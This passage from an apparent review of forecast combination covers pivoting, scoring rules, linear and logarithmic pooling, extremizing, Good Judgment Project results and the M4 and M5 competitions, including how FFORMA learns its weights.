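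Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for an estimate and a guess at the average estimate of everyone else. Palley developed this method, which he called pivoting, in his dissertation, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* (2016). It works because people know that others share the public information, so their guesses about others stay closer to that information than their own estimates do.

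Suppose public information points to 100 visitors, the true number is 120, and each person in a large crowd also has a private clue. The clues average 120, and each person weights the clue and the public information equally. Someone whose clue points to 130 estimates 115. That person's best guess is that other people's clues also average 115, so their estimates should average 107.5, halfway between 100 and 115. Across the crowd, the estimates average 110, and the guesses of other people's estimates average 105.

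The minimal pivot adds the gap between the two averages to the average estimate, which gives 110 + 5 = 115. This is too small an adjustment here, and *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes adding the gap twice, which gives exactly 120. If half of the crowd had no private clue, the two averages would be 105 and 101.25, and adding the gap twice would give only 112.5. In this model, Rilling proves, adding up to twice the gap never gives a large crowd a higher expected squared error than the simple average, but adding more than twice the gap can.

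He tested both versions on twelve sets of data from earlier experiments. The table gives the root mean square error for six of them.

| Task | Simple average | Gap added once | Gap added twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419.3 | 399.1 | 381.9 |
| Prices of groceries | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| Biased coins, everyone sees different extra flips | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.29 |
| Biased coins, some people see different extra flips | 12.77 | 10.74 | 9.36 |
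| Biased coins, some people see the same extra flips | 9.30 | 8.53 | 8.54 |
| College basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

In the coin tasks, people estimated the chance of heads after seeing some flips that everyone saw, and the experimenters chose who saw more. When people saw different extra flips, as the model assumes, pivoting reduced the error by up to 30%. When the better-informed people all saw the same extra flips, the model no longer applied, and the error fell by only about 8%. Adding the gap twice reduced the error by about 9% for food and 13% for groceries, and hardly at all for basketball. It beat the simple average in all twelve data sets, but did badly in crowds of about five people, because the difference between two averages is very noisy in such a small group.

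Pivoting needs no past record, so it suits questions that come up only once. But it requires an extra question, which the large economic surveys in the previous section generally don't include. It also relies on people having a reasonable idea of what others think.

A forecasting service can also limit how much information its forecasters share. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Da and Huang (2020) worked with Estimize, a website that collects earnings forecasts from its users, and restricted the information available for randomly selected stocks and users. Independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus, and Estimize switched to a "blind" platform in November 2015.

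Wallis's example shows why this can work. If the ten forecasters ignored the public signal and reported only their private ones, each would have an MSE of 1, twice as high as before. Their average would have an MSE of 0.1, close to the lowest possible, 0.09. The average would improve even though each forecast got worse, so a service that pays forecasters only for their own accuracy may get a less accurate average.

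### Pooling the information itself

If averaging wastes information, a forecaster who has the underlying data might do better by putting it all into one model. Engle, Granger and Kraft recommended this in 1984, writing that "one should combine the information that goes into the models". Diebold and Pauly replied in 1990 that pooling information is often "either impossible or prohibitively costly", especially when forecasts are needed at short notice.

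Huang and Lee (2010), in *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?*, show that pooling information can be less accurate than averaging forecasts, even when pooling is possible and the pooled model is exactly right, because the pooled model has more coefficients to estimate and each one adds error. Suppose that two predictors with a variance of 1 each raise the outcome by 0.5 per unit, and that the unpredictable part of the outcome also has a variance of 1. One forecaster fits a model with both predictors, and another fits a separate model for each and averages the two forecasts. By Huang and Lee's approximate formula, averaging is more accurate with fewer than 12 past observations if the predictors are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.8, averaging is more accurate with up to about 120, because each predictor carries much of the other's information.

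With unlimited data, a correct pooled model always forecasts at least as well as a combination of forecasts. But if the model leaves out a relevant variable, averaging the forecasts can be more accurate even in large samples. Huang and Lee also used 12 predictors to forecast the equity premium, the return on shares above that on a safe investment. Combinations with equal or nearly equal weights were generally the best and beat every method of pooling the predictors.

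Granger's argument still holds, since it concerns forecasters who already know how each piece of information affects the outcome. Huang and Lee's forecasters have to learn this from limited data, and their errors in doing so can reduce accuracy more than averaging does.

### The review's other proposals

Granger suggested combining whatever forecasts are available, "even if some are rather inefficient". The public forecast in Wallis's example shows how a poor forecast can be valuable. Much later work has instead tried to screen out weak forecasts. Elliott and Liao, for example, average only a subset. Screening leaves fewer weights to estimate, but it can discard a forecast that would help to correct the others.

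He also listed forecasts for more than one period ahead among the unsolved problems. Year-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters have three of their four quarters in common, so the same surprises affect both and their errors are correlated over time, and 20 quarters of data contain only about five separate years. Clements mentions later methods that allow for this correlation when estimating weights. They make better use of the data, but the number of separate years is still small.

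Granger's proposal on encompassing has had a much larger following. One forecast encompasses another if adding the other brings no gain, so that the best weight on it is zero. Charles Nelson in 1972 and Granger and Newbold in 1973 had called such a forecast "conditionally efficient". Granger and Newbold wanted econometricians to meet this standard against Box–Jenkins forecasts. Merely being more accurate wasn't enough for them, because a large model of the economy ought to contain everything useful in a simple extrapolation. Chong and Hendry linked the idea to encompassing in 1986, and it now has a standard test:

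e₁ = w × (f₂ − f₁) + error.

If w is zero, the gap between the forecasts doesn't help to predict the errors of forecast 1, so forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2. This regression, which estimates Bates and Granger's weight, is now used to test whether to combine the forecasts at all.

Econometricians who test for encompassing usually want one model that makes its rivals unnecessary, while forecasters who combine accept that all their models are flawed. Diebold tried to reconcile the two literatures in a paper from the same year as Granger's review. There is no reason to combine if one model encompasses all the others. If none does, that means a better model is possible, and combining is a practical substitute until somebody builds it.

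Testing forecasts in pairs can mislead, however. In Wallis's example, each of the ten forecasters' forecasts encompasses the public forecast, because each forecaster has already made the best use of the public signal. A statistician who tested the public forecast against each of the ten would drop it. Yet when it is added to a combination of all ten, it has a weight of −0.82 and cuts the MSE by two thirds. Hendry and Clements also warned in 2002 that no general proof supports keeping only the forecasts that no other encompasses.

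Granger's final suggestion was to combine quantiles. The 90% quantile for the museum is the daily attendance it should stay below on nine days out of ten. If one forecaster puts it at 130 and another at 150, a simple combination is their average, 140. Granger saw this as a step towards combining whole probability distributions. Wallis wrote in 2011 that nobody had taken up the methods Granger proposed, though averaging quantiles has since become common in epidemic forecasting.

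## Combining probabilities and whole distributions

Most research on combining has dealt with forecasts that consist of a single number, unlike Granger's proposal on quantiles. Wang and colleagues point out that a single number is not enough information for making decisions.

Suppose the museum can hire an extra guard for £100 a day, and being a guard short on a day with more than 130 visitors costs it £500. Hiring pays whenever the probability of more than 130 visitors is above 100/500, or 20%. Two forecasters both expect 100 visitors and describe their uncertainty with a normal distribution, one with a standard deviation of 20 and the other with 40. They put the probability of more than 130 visitors at 7% and 23%, so only the second would recommend hiring the guard, even though their single-number forecasts are the same.

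### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Brier's original version adds the same calculation for the event not happening, which doubles every score.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't. For a continuous distribution, the density at the outcome replaces the probability. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score, which can't be worse than 1. A forecaster who gave a probability of 0.001 to something that happened scores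 −6.9, and one who gave it zero scores minus infinity.

Both scores are proper, which means forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Exaggerating to 75% worsens it to 0.2625.

The museum acts at a probability of 20%, but other users of the same forecast will have other thresholds. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue that if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the forecasts with the best Brier score also lead to the best decisions.

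Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance on 40 occasions and it happens on 28 of them, or 70%, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Someone who forecasts a 25% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on a quarter of days, is also perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A useful forecast is also sharp, meaning that it concentrates probability on a narrow range of outcomes.

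Statisticians check the calibration of whole distributions by finding where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution, as a percentile. If the forecast of a day's attendance is a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and 120 people come, the outcome is at the 84th percentile. Over many days, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 if the forecasts are well calibrated. They bunch in the middle if the distributions are too wide, and at both ends if they are too narrow.

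### Three ways to combine distributions

Take two normal forecasts with a mean of 0 and variances of 1 and 4, and give them equal weight.

- The linear pool averages the two densities at every possible value. With equal means, its variance is the average of the variances, (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5.
- The logarithmic pool raises each density to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales them so that the total probability is one. With normal forecasts the result is also normal, and 1 divided by its variance is the average of 1/1 and 1/4. That is 0.625, so the variance is 1.6.
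- Quantile averaging takes the average of the two 10% quantiles, the average of the two 90% quantiles, and so on. The standard deviations of 1 and 2 average to 1.5, so the variance is 2.25.

| Method | Variance | Chance of an outcome more than 4 away from 0 | Mean if the forecasters' means are 1 and 3 | Variance if the means are 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.5 | 2.3% | 2 | 3.5 |
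| Logarithmic pool | 1.6 | 0.2% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Quantile averaging | 2.25 | 0.8% | 2 | 2.25 |

In the last two columns, the more confident forecaster has a mean of 1 and the other a mean of 3. The variance of the linear pool is now the average variance plus the average squared distance of the forecasters' means from the pool's mean. Both means are 1 away from the pool's mean of 2, so disagreement adds 1 to the variance. The other two methods add nothing for disagreement. Wallis mentions studies of British and American survey forecasts that use the linear pool's formula to separate uncertainty from disagreement.

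Whether to count the forecasters' disagreement as uncertainty depends on why they disagree. Suppose one museum forecaster thinks a festival will take place next door and expects 200 visitors, while another thinks it won't and expects 100, each with a standard deviation of 10. The linear pool has one peak at 100 and another at 200. The logarithmic pool and the quantile average both centre on 150 with a standard deviation of 10, so they almost rule out what either forecaster expects. But if the forecasters disagree only because each has made separate small mistakes, the average of their means is better than either, and the linear pool makes the combined forecast look less certain than it should.

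The logarithmic pool also moves the mean towards the more confident forecaster, to 1.4. Wallis points out that it weights each forecaster's mean by 1 divided by that forecaster's variance, so its mean is more accurate than the simple average when the stated variances are right and unequal. If the more confident forecaster is overconfident, the pool gives that forecaster too much weight.

For a single event, the logarithmic pool averages the log odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 have odds of 1 and 9, so the pooled odds are √(1 × 9) = 3 and the pooled probability is 0.75, compared with 0.7 in the linear pool. If any forecast is 0, the logarithmic pool is 0 regardless of the others.

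The main theoretical attraction of the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether the forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling. If two forecasters give odds of 1 and 9, their pooled odds are √(1 × 9) = 3, and new evidence that triples the odds raises them to 9. If the forecasters update first, their odds become 3 and 27, which also pool to 9. The linear pool gives a probability of 0.875 if they pool first and 0.857 if they update first.

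The linear pool has been the usual choice since Zarnowitz published averages of the distributions for inflation and GNP growth in the new American survey in 1969. The logarithmic pool seems to have started with an unpublished 1972 manuscript by Michael Bacharach, who credited Peter Hammond. Wallis compared the two in a simulation where one forecaster saw only the latest value of a series and the other saw only the value before it. Both forecasters were calibrated, but both pools were too wide, especially the linear pool. In one setting, the forecasters' variances were 10.26 and 1, while the linear pool's variance was 7.94 and the logarithmic pool's was 1.82. Results from real data are less clear. Kascha and Ravazzolo found no consistent winner for inflation in four countries, while a study at Norway's central bank found the logarithmic pool seemed better calibrated for Norwegian growth and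 inflation.

### Why a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each get a separate clue that is right 70% of the time. Each forecasts either 0.7 or 0.3 and is perfectly calibrated. When both forecast 0.7, the average is 0.7, but the event happens 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84% of the time.

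Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) used percentiles in *Combining Predictive Distributions* to show that the same thing happens with whole distributions. An outcome at one forecaster's 90th percentile and another's 50th is at the 70th percentile of their equally weighted linear pool. Averaging pulls the percentiles towards the middle unless the forecasters always agree, so if the component forecasts are calibrated, the pool is too wide.

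They describe two remedies. The spread-adjusted pool multiplies the width of every component by the same factor, usually below 1, before averaging. The beta-transformed pool passes the linear pool's cumulative probabilities through a curve with two adjustable parameters. If both parameters are 1, the pool is unchanged. If both are 2, the curve is 3x² − 2x³, so a cumulative probability of 0.7 becomes 0.78 and one of 0.3 becomes 0.22, and the distribution gets narrower.

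Gneiting and Ranjan tested these methods on three sets of data, using separate data to estimate the weights and other parameters. The first is a simulation of three forecasters with public and private information, much as in Granger's model. The second consists of two-day-ahead forecasts of the maximum temperature at Seattle's airport from eight versions of a weather model. The third has two models of daily returns on the S&P 500. The table gives average logarithmic scores, which can be compared only within a column.

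| Method | Simulation (500 cases) | Seattle temperature (559 days) | S&P 500 returns (4,298 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single forecast | −1.992 | −2.041 | 3.458 |
| Linear pool | −1.922 | −2.010 | 3.469 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | −1.892 | −1.961 | 3.470 |
| Beta-transformed pool | −1.886 | −1.960 | 3.470 |

A difference of 0.05, as between the linear and beta-transformed pools for Seattle, means that the better method gave about 5% more density to what happened. The linear pool beat every individual forecast in all three sets, even though it was too wide. For the S&P 500, the corrections improved the forecast very little because the linear pool was only slightly too wide.

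Gneiting and Ranjan also explain that the linear pool often does well in practice because many forecasters and models are overconfident, and the pool's extra width makes up for it. The corrections need data, so the plain linear pool may be better when the record is short. The beta-transformed pool is still the less common method, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025). *Comparison of Combination Methods to Create Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts for Seasonal Influenza* (2022) also applies it to 27 influenza models.

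A correction curve estimated once will be wrong whenever the errors change. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) instead adjusts the curve after every outcome, in the direction that would have most improved the latest forecast. Another version also uses the shape of the current combined forecast, which can give an early sign that the calibration is about to change. This version had the best logarithmic scores in simulations where the miscalibration switched back and forth. With nine exchange rates and American inflation, recalibration generally made the percentiles more even, but it improved accuracy mainly where the original forecasts were badly calibrated. Wu and Griffin explain this by showing that the largest possible gain in the expected logarithmic score is a measure of how far the percentiles are from an even spread.

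### Choosing weights by the logarithmic score

Bates and Granger's weights minimise squared errors, which do not measure whether a distribution is too wide or too narrow. In 2007, Hall and Mitchell proposed choosing the weights of a linear pool to maximise its average logarithmic score over past outcomes. Geweke and Amisano called such combinations optimal prediction pools and published a study of them in 2011.

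Suppose that on four occasions forecaster A gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 to what happened, and B gave 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. A's average logarithmic score is −0.96 and B's is −1.03. The best weight on A is 0.65, which gives a score of −0.85. B scores worse overall but still gets a weight of 0.35 because it did well on the one occasion when A did badly. Equal weights give −0.86, so the gain from finding the best weights is again tiny.

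Bayesian model averaging, an older method, weights each model by the probability that it is the true one. If A and B start equally likely, A gets a weight of 0.57 after these four outcomes. If the same pattern repeats to make 40 outcomes, A's weight rises to 0.95, while the weight that maximises the logarithmic score stays at 0.65. Moving all the weight to one model makes sense if that model is true, but it discards a useful forecast if every model is wrong in some way.

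Later methods let the weights change over time. According to Wu and Griffin, Del Negro and colleagues found in 2016 that such weights beat equal weights, fixed optimal weights and Bayesian model averaging in real time. But in 2023 Diebold and colleagues maximised the logarithmic score with penalties that favour small groups and equal weights. They found that a simple average of a few well-chosen forecasters did at least as well as more complex weighting. Gneiting and Ranjan's S&P 500 results agree with Geweke and Amisano's observation that more elaborate methods gain little on these data.

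### Extremizing

Extremizing means moving an averaged probability away from one half, towards 0 or 1. The usual formula is

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which multiplies the log odds by a. If a is 1, nothing changes.

Suppose five forecasters all say 0.7. Both the linear and the logarithmic pool give 0.7, which is odds of 2.33. Doubling the log odds (a = 2) squares the odds to 5.44 and gives a probability of 0.84. If the five started from even odds and had independent evidence, each forecaster's evidence would multiply the odds by 2.33, and together they would reach odds of 2.33⁵ = 69, or a probability of 0.99. If their only evidence were the same newspaper article, 0.7 would be right. This is Granger's argument about private information, applied to probabilities.

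Adding up the log odds in full can give too extreme a forecast even when the experts have separate evidence. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), two experts forecast whether a coin will come up heads tomorrow. Its chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Each expert has seen one flip come up heads, so each says 2/3. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because two heads out of two are stronger evidence than one. Adding up the log odds would give 4/5, which is too high because both flips are evidence about the same unknown chance of heads.

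Baron and colleagues give a further reason for extremizing, which applies even if all the forecasters have the same information. If the right probability is 0.9, an error can raise a forecast by at most 0.1 but can lower it by as much as 0.9. Suppose one forecaster triples the correct odds of 9 and another divides them by three. Their forecasts are 0.96 and 0.75, which average only 0.86. Averaging the log odds gives exactly 0.9, and the median of a large group would also avoid this bias. But the median still needs extremizing if forecasters make their forecasts less extreme to allow for information they lack. If each of them halves their log odds to do this, setting a to 2 reverses it.

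### Tests in the Good Judgment Project

Most of the evidence on extremizing comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about world events between a month and a year away. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill somebody in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament.

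Baron and colleagues used data from the project's first year, when 1,973 people answered 102 questions, 47 each on average. They took about 80 questions with two possible answers and split the forecasters on each question by how expert they rated themselves. They then looked for the value of a that gave the lowest Brier score.

| Forecasters | Combination | Best a | Brier score before extremizing | Brier score after |
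|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Extremizing lowered the score by 9% to 29%. The median needed less extremizing than the mean, and experts' forecasts needed less than other people's, which fits both reasons above. The best combination was the extremized mean of the forecasts from people who did not consider themselves experts.

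The gains are somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose a on the same questions they scored, and they describe the results as illustrative. The values of a are also less certain than they look. Leaving out any one question changed the 2.43 by only about 0.05, but the standard margin of error is about nine times that. The true best value for the experts' mean could easily be 2 or 3, so the difference between experts and others may be partly due to chance.

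Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, combined the forecasts as log odds, with only one parameter. On forecasts by more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events, their method beat several widely used ways of combining probabilities.

The project also compared averages of individual forecasts with forecasts from teams and from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues) reports that teams and markets consistently beat the averages. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) also reports that market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of people's forecasts over two seasons. But team forecasts beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then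 recalibrated the result. This advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, says the median forecast of its "superforecasters", the project's best performers, was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team's. That advantage reflects selection, training and teamwork as well as the method of combining forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) also discusses a flaw in tournament scoring. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards. The question closes if the event happens, and the score is the average of the daily Brier scores, where lower is better. Forecasting 60% until halfway and then 0% gives an expected score of 0.168, while forecasting 75% and then 0% gives 0.15. Exaggerating therefore improves the expected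 score, although the Brier score itself is proper. But even an unfair advantage of 10% to 20% would not have changed the winner.

### When extremizing makes forecasts worse

Extremizing helps only if the average is too cautious. Baron and colleagues found some sets of forecasts for which the best a was below 1, presumably because people's judgments were much too extreme. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing. The team members share most of what they know, so averaging their forecasts loses little private information.

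*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, for a model in which forecasters have different amounts of information, that a small push away from one half is more likely to improve the combined forecast than to harm it. The proof doesn't cover large pushes. If a is 2.5, a forecast of 0.95 becomes 0.9994. This improves the average Brier score as long as fewer than about 2.5% of such events fail to happen, but it improves the average logarithmic score only if fewer than about 1.1% do. A value of a tuned to the Brier score can therefore be a bad choice for someone who would suffer badly from a confident mistake.

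The factor also has to be estimated, so it may suit past forecasts better than new ones. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises this objection and tests a rule by the computer scientist Eric Neyman that sets the factor from theory. The rule did well on questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, although its assumptions don't clearly apply there. Combining forecasts from AI models requires correcting for different biases, and *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) includes a statistical calibration step to do this.

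The formula's most basic assumption is that forecasts should move away from one half. Suppose the five forecasters who say 0.7 all know that events of this kind happen 90% of the time. Each must then have evidence against the event. If their evidence is independent, the right answer is about 0.01, and extremizing to 0.84 moves the forecast in the wrong direction. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* asks forecasters to predict the others' average forecast, much as pivoting does. The method uses their answers to estimate the shared starting point, then moves the average away from it. It needs no past data, and in experiments it improved calibration even when the shared starting point was misleading.

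## Forecasting competitions and business practice

In a forecasting competition, many people forecast the same set of series. The organisers keep the outcomes hidden and score every entry with the same measures. Competitions are a good way to test combining because they cover so many series, and luck matters much less across a thousand series than across Clemen and Winkler's 25 or so quarters of GNP. Every test is also out of sample, because entrants haven't seen the outcomes. The best-known competitions are the M competitions, named after their founder, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis.

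### From 1,001 series to 3,003

In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 series, with one person running them all. After a discussion at the Royal Statistical Society, Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues compared 24 methods on 1,001 series and had experts run each method (*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, 1982). The series came from firms, industries, national accounts and population statistics, and the forecasts went up to 18 months, eight quarters or six years ahead. Box–Jenkins took more than an hour per series, so the expert running it forecast only every ninth series.

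One entry, a simple average of six automatic methods, was more accurate on average than the methods it combined. Another entry weighted the same six by the covariances of their past errors and did slightly worse than the simple average, another example of the forecast combination puzzle. The ranking of the 24 methods depended on the measure of error, sometimes considerably.

Makridakis and Winkler (1983), in *Averages of Forecasts*, used the same 1,001 series to study how many methods to average. The error fell as they added methods, and Armstrong reports that five methods gave most of the possible gain. Accuracy also varied less from one combination to another, so it mattered less which methods a forecaster chose. Suppose five methods forecast 92, 96, 100, 104 and 108 visitors for the museum. A forecaster who picks one method could get a forecast as low as 92 or as high as 108. The average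 of any two lies between 94 and 106, and the average of any four between 98 and 102.

The M3 competition, published in 2000, used 3,003 time series. The most accurate entry overall was the Theta method, which averages two forecasts. One extrapolates a straight trend line, and the other extrapolates a line that exaggerates the recent bends in the series.

Hibon and Theodoros Evgeniou used the M3 data in *To combine or not to combine* (2005) to question the usual case for combining. On average across the series, the best single method did as well as the best combination. But they identified the best method with hindsight, and a forecaster has to choose beforehand. They found that picking a combination at random was 56% less risky than picking a single method at random, where risk concerns how much accuracy a forecaster can lose through a bad choice. In their view, the main benefit of combining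 is that it protects forecasters who don't know which method to trust.

### The M4 competition

By the time of the next large competition, M4, researchers had tested so many methods on the M3 data that new ones risked fitting those particular series too closely, a problem Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) mention in *The M4 competition*. M4 ran from January to May 2018 and had 100,000 series, which the organisers drew at random from a database of 900,000. The sample included 48,000 monthly, 24,000 quarterly and 23,000 yearly series, and the rest were weekly, daily or hourly.

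The main score, the overall weighted average (OWA), combined two measures. The symmetric percentage error divides the size of the miss by the average of the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 110 visitors when 90 come has an error of 20/100, or 20%. The scaled error divides the miss by the typical past change from one period to the next, or from the same season a year earlier. If attendance usually changes by 8 visitors and the forecast misses by 6, the scaled error is 0.75. The organisers divided each measure by a naive forecast's score on the same measure and averaged the two ratios.

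The organisers' benchmark was a simple average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) reports that only 17 methods beat it. Of those 17, 12 were combinations, mostly of statistical methods, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*. None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat the benchmark.

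| Rank | Entry | How it made its forecasts | OWA below the benchmark's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smyl | Exponential smoothing and a neural network, trained together | 8.6% |
| 2 | FFORMA | Nine methods, with weights learned from the features of each series | 6.7% |
| 3 | Pawlikowski and colleagues | Several methods, with weights based on past accuracy | 6.3% |
| 5 | Fiorucci and Louzada | Three methods, with weights based on past accuracy | 6.1% |
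| 6 | Petropoulos and Svetunkov | Median of four methods | 5.6% |
| 7 | Shaub | For yearly series, a simple average of three methods | 4.2% |

Slawek Smyl, who worked at Uber, merged two kinds of model into one instead of averaging their separate forecasts, though he also averaged the output of many trained copies of the merged model. FFORMA is the most successful entry that combined separate forecasts, as Bates and Granger did.

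### How FFORMA learns its weights

Montero-Manso (2018), in *Methodology*, describes the version of FFORMA (Feature-based Forecast Model Averaging) that he entered in M4 with Thiyanga Talagala, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos. It combines nine methods, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing, Theta, a small neural network and the naive forecast, which repeats the last value. All nine were available in a free software package.

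The team first cut off the end of each M4 series, ran the nine methods on what remained, and scored the forecasts against the removed part. This gave nine errors for each series.

Next they computed 42 features of each shortened series, such as its length, how strongly each value resembles the one before, and how strong its trend and seasonal pattern are. To measure the strength of the trend, for example, FFORMA removes the seasonal pattern and separates the rest into a smooth trend and a remainder. The strength is 1 minus the variance of the remainder divided by the variance of the trend and remainder together, or zero if the result is negative. If these variances are 4 and 20, the strength is 0.8.

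A program then used gradient-boosted decision trees to learn a rule that turns the 42 features into nine scores, one per method. Each tree sorts the series by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the trend strength is above 0.6, and raises or lowers a method's score accordingly. The program adds trees one at a time, each reducing the error left by the earlier ones.

FFORMA turns the scores into weights with the softmax formula:

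weight on method i = exp(scoreᵢ) / (sum of exp(score) over all methods).

With three methods and scores of 1, 0 and −1, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Weights calculated this way are always positive and add up to one, so the extreme weights that ruined some of Clemen and Winkler's forecasts can't occur.

To judge a set of weights, the program multiplies each method's error in the practice competition by its weight and adds up the results. If the three methods had errors of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2, the total is 0.86. The program adds trees that lower the sum of these totals across all the series. The team then computed the features of the full series, ran the nine methods again and averaged their forecasts with the learned weights.

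FFORMA's training minimises the weighted average of the methods' errors, not the error of the combined forecast, so it ignores how errors cancel. For example, if ARIMA is usually too high on a certain kind of series and Theta usually too low, training gives the pair no extra weight. If the best method could always be identified from a series' features, FFORMA would give it all the weight. In practice the features are an imperfect guide, so the weights stay spread out and the combined forecast still benefits from errors cancelling.

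Learning from many series avoids the shortage of past errors that makes estimated weights unreliable. Some yearly series in M4 had only 13 observations. Holding out the last six, the number of years that entrants had to forecast, leaves seven for fitting the methods and a single practice run for estimating nine weights. Even with 20 past errors for each method, Elliott and Liao's rule implies that estimating nine weights for one series would raise the error variance by 8/20, or 40%. FFORMA instead estimates one rule from 100,000 series, so a short series with a strong trend gets weights that worked for thousands of others like it.

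Bates and Granger's method assumes that the errors on a series will behave in future as they did in the past, while FFORMA assumes that series with similar features suit similar weights. FFORMA's assumption was plausible in M4, where the training data were the earlier parts of the same series that the team had to forecast. A firm with 50 unusual series would have less reason to trust it. Wang and colleagues point out that the approach needs a large and diverse collection of series, though forecasters can add simulated ones.

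The idea of matching methods to features is older. In 1992 Fred Collopy and Armstrong wrote 99 rules for weighting four methods by 18 features. FFORMS, a forerunner of FFORMA, learned from data but treated the task as classification, so it gave nearly all the weight to one method, as *FFORMPP* (2019) explains. FFORMA spread the weight, and *FRANS* (2022) reports that it was 10% more accurate than selecting a single model and that removing any one method from the pool reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. Ankile and Krange (2022), in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, later beat FFORMA on the M4 data with a more diverse pool and automatically generated features.

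### How much the learned weights added

*A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020) describes the entry that came sixth. It used the median of the forecasts from four methods (two kinds of exponential smoothing, ARIMA and a version of Theta), which is the average of the middle two. FFORMA's error was only about 1.2% lower.

Using the median instead of a simple average also made little difference overall. A simple average of the same four methods would have had a percentage error 0.3% higher and the same scaled error. The exception was the hourly data, where one of the four methods did very badly and the simple average's percentage error was 16% higher than the median's. Across all the data, the individual methods had percentage errors 2.6% to 8.5% higher than the median's.

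The organisers' benchmark was also a simple average, but of three closely related methods. Petropoulos and Svetunkov used four methods that were more varied, and even a simple average of these would have beaten the benchmark by more than 5%. FFORMA's lead over the benchmark therefore probably came mostly from a better pool of methods and partly from the learned weights. We can't work out the exact split by comparing the two entries, because their pools differ.

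Petropoulos also took the median of the top six entries' forecasts. Its average rank across the series was significantly better than that of any single entry, but its average error was about the same as theirs. The six entries probably already had most of the benefit of averaging.

### M5, M6 and pretrained models

M4's series were unlike those that some firms forecast, because most stood alone, without data on prices, promotions or related products to help explain them. In M5, held in 2020, entrants forecast daily sales at ten Walmart stores for the next 28 days. The 42,840 series ranged from sales of one product in one store, which were often zero on a given day, to total sales across all ten stores.

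The winner, YeonJun In, was a student who used gradient-boosted trees to forecast the sales themselves, not to choose weights. He trained some models on a whole store and others on one category or department, then gave the forecasts for each product equal weights. His error was more than 22% below that of the best benchmark. In *Forecasting with trees*, Januschowski, Wang and colleagues write that the prevalence of such trees among the top entries may be the competition's most eye-catching result. Machine learning had done poorly in M4 when entrants used it alone, but here each model could learn from thousands of related series, along with prices and calendar events.

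In a 2021 study described by Wang and colleagues, Julia Gastinger and others tested many ways of combining forecasts on data from M3, M4, M5 and American economic statistics. The best method differed from one source to the next, but simple averages gave the largest gains overall.

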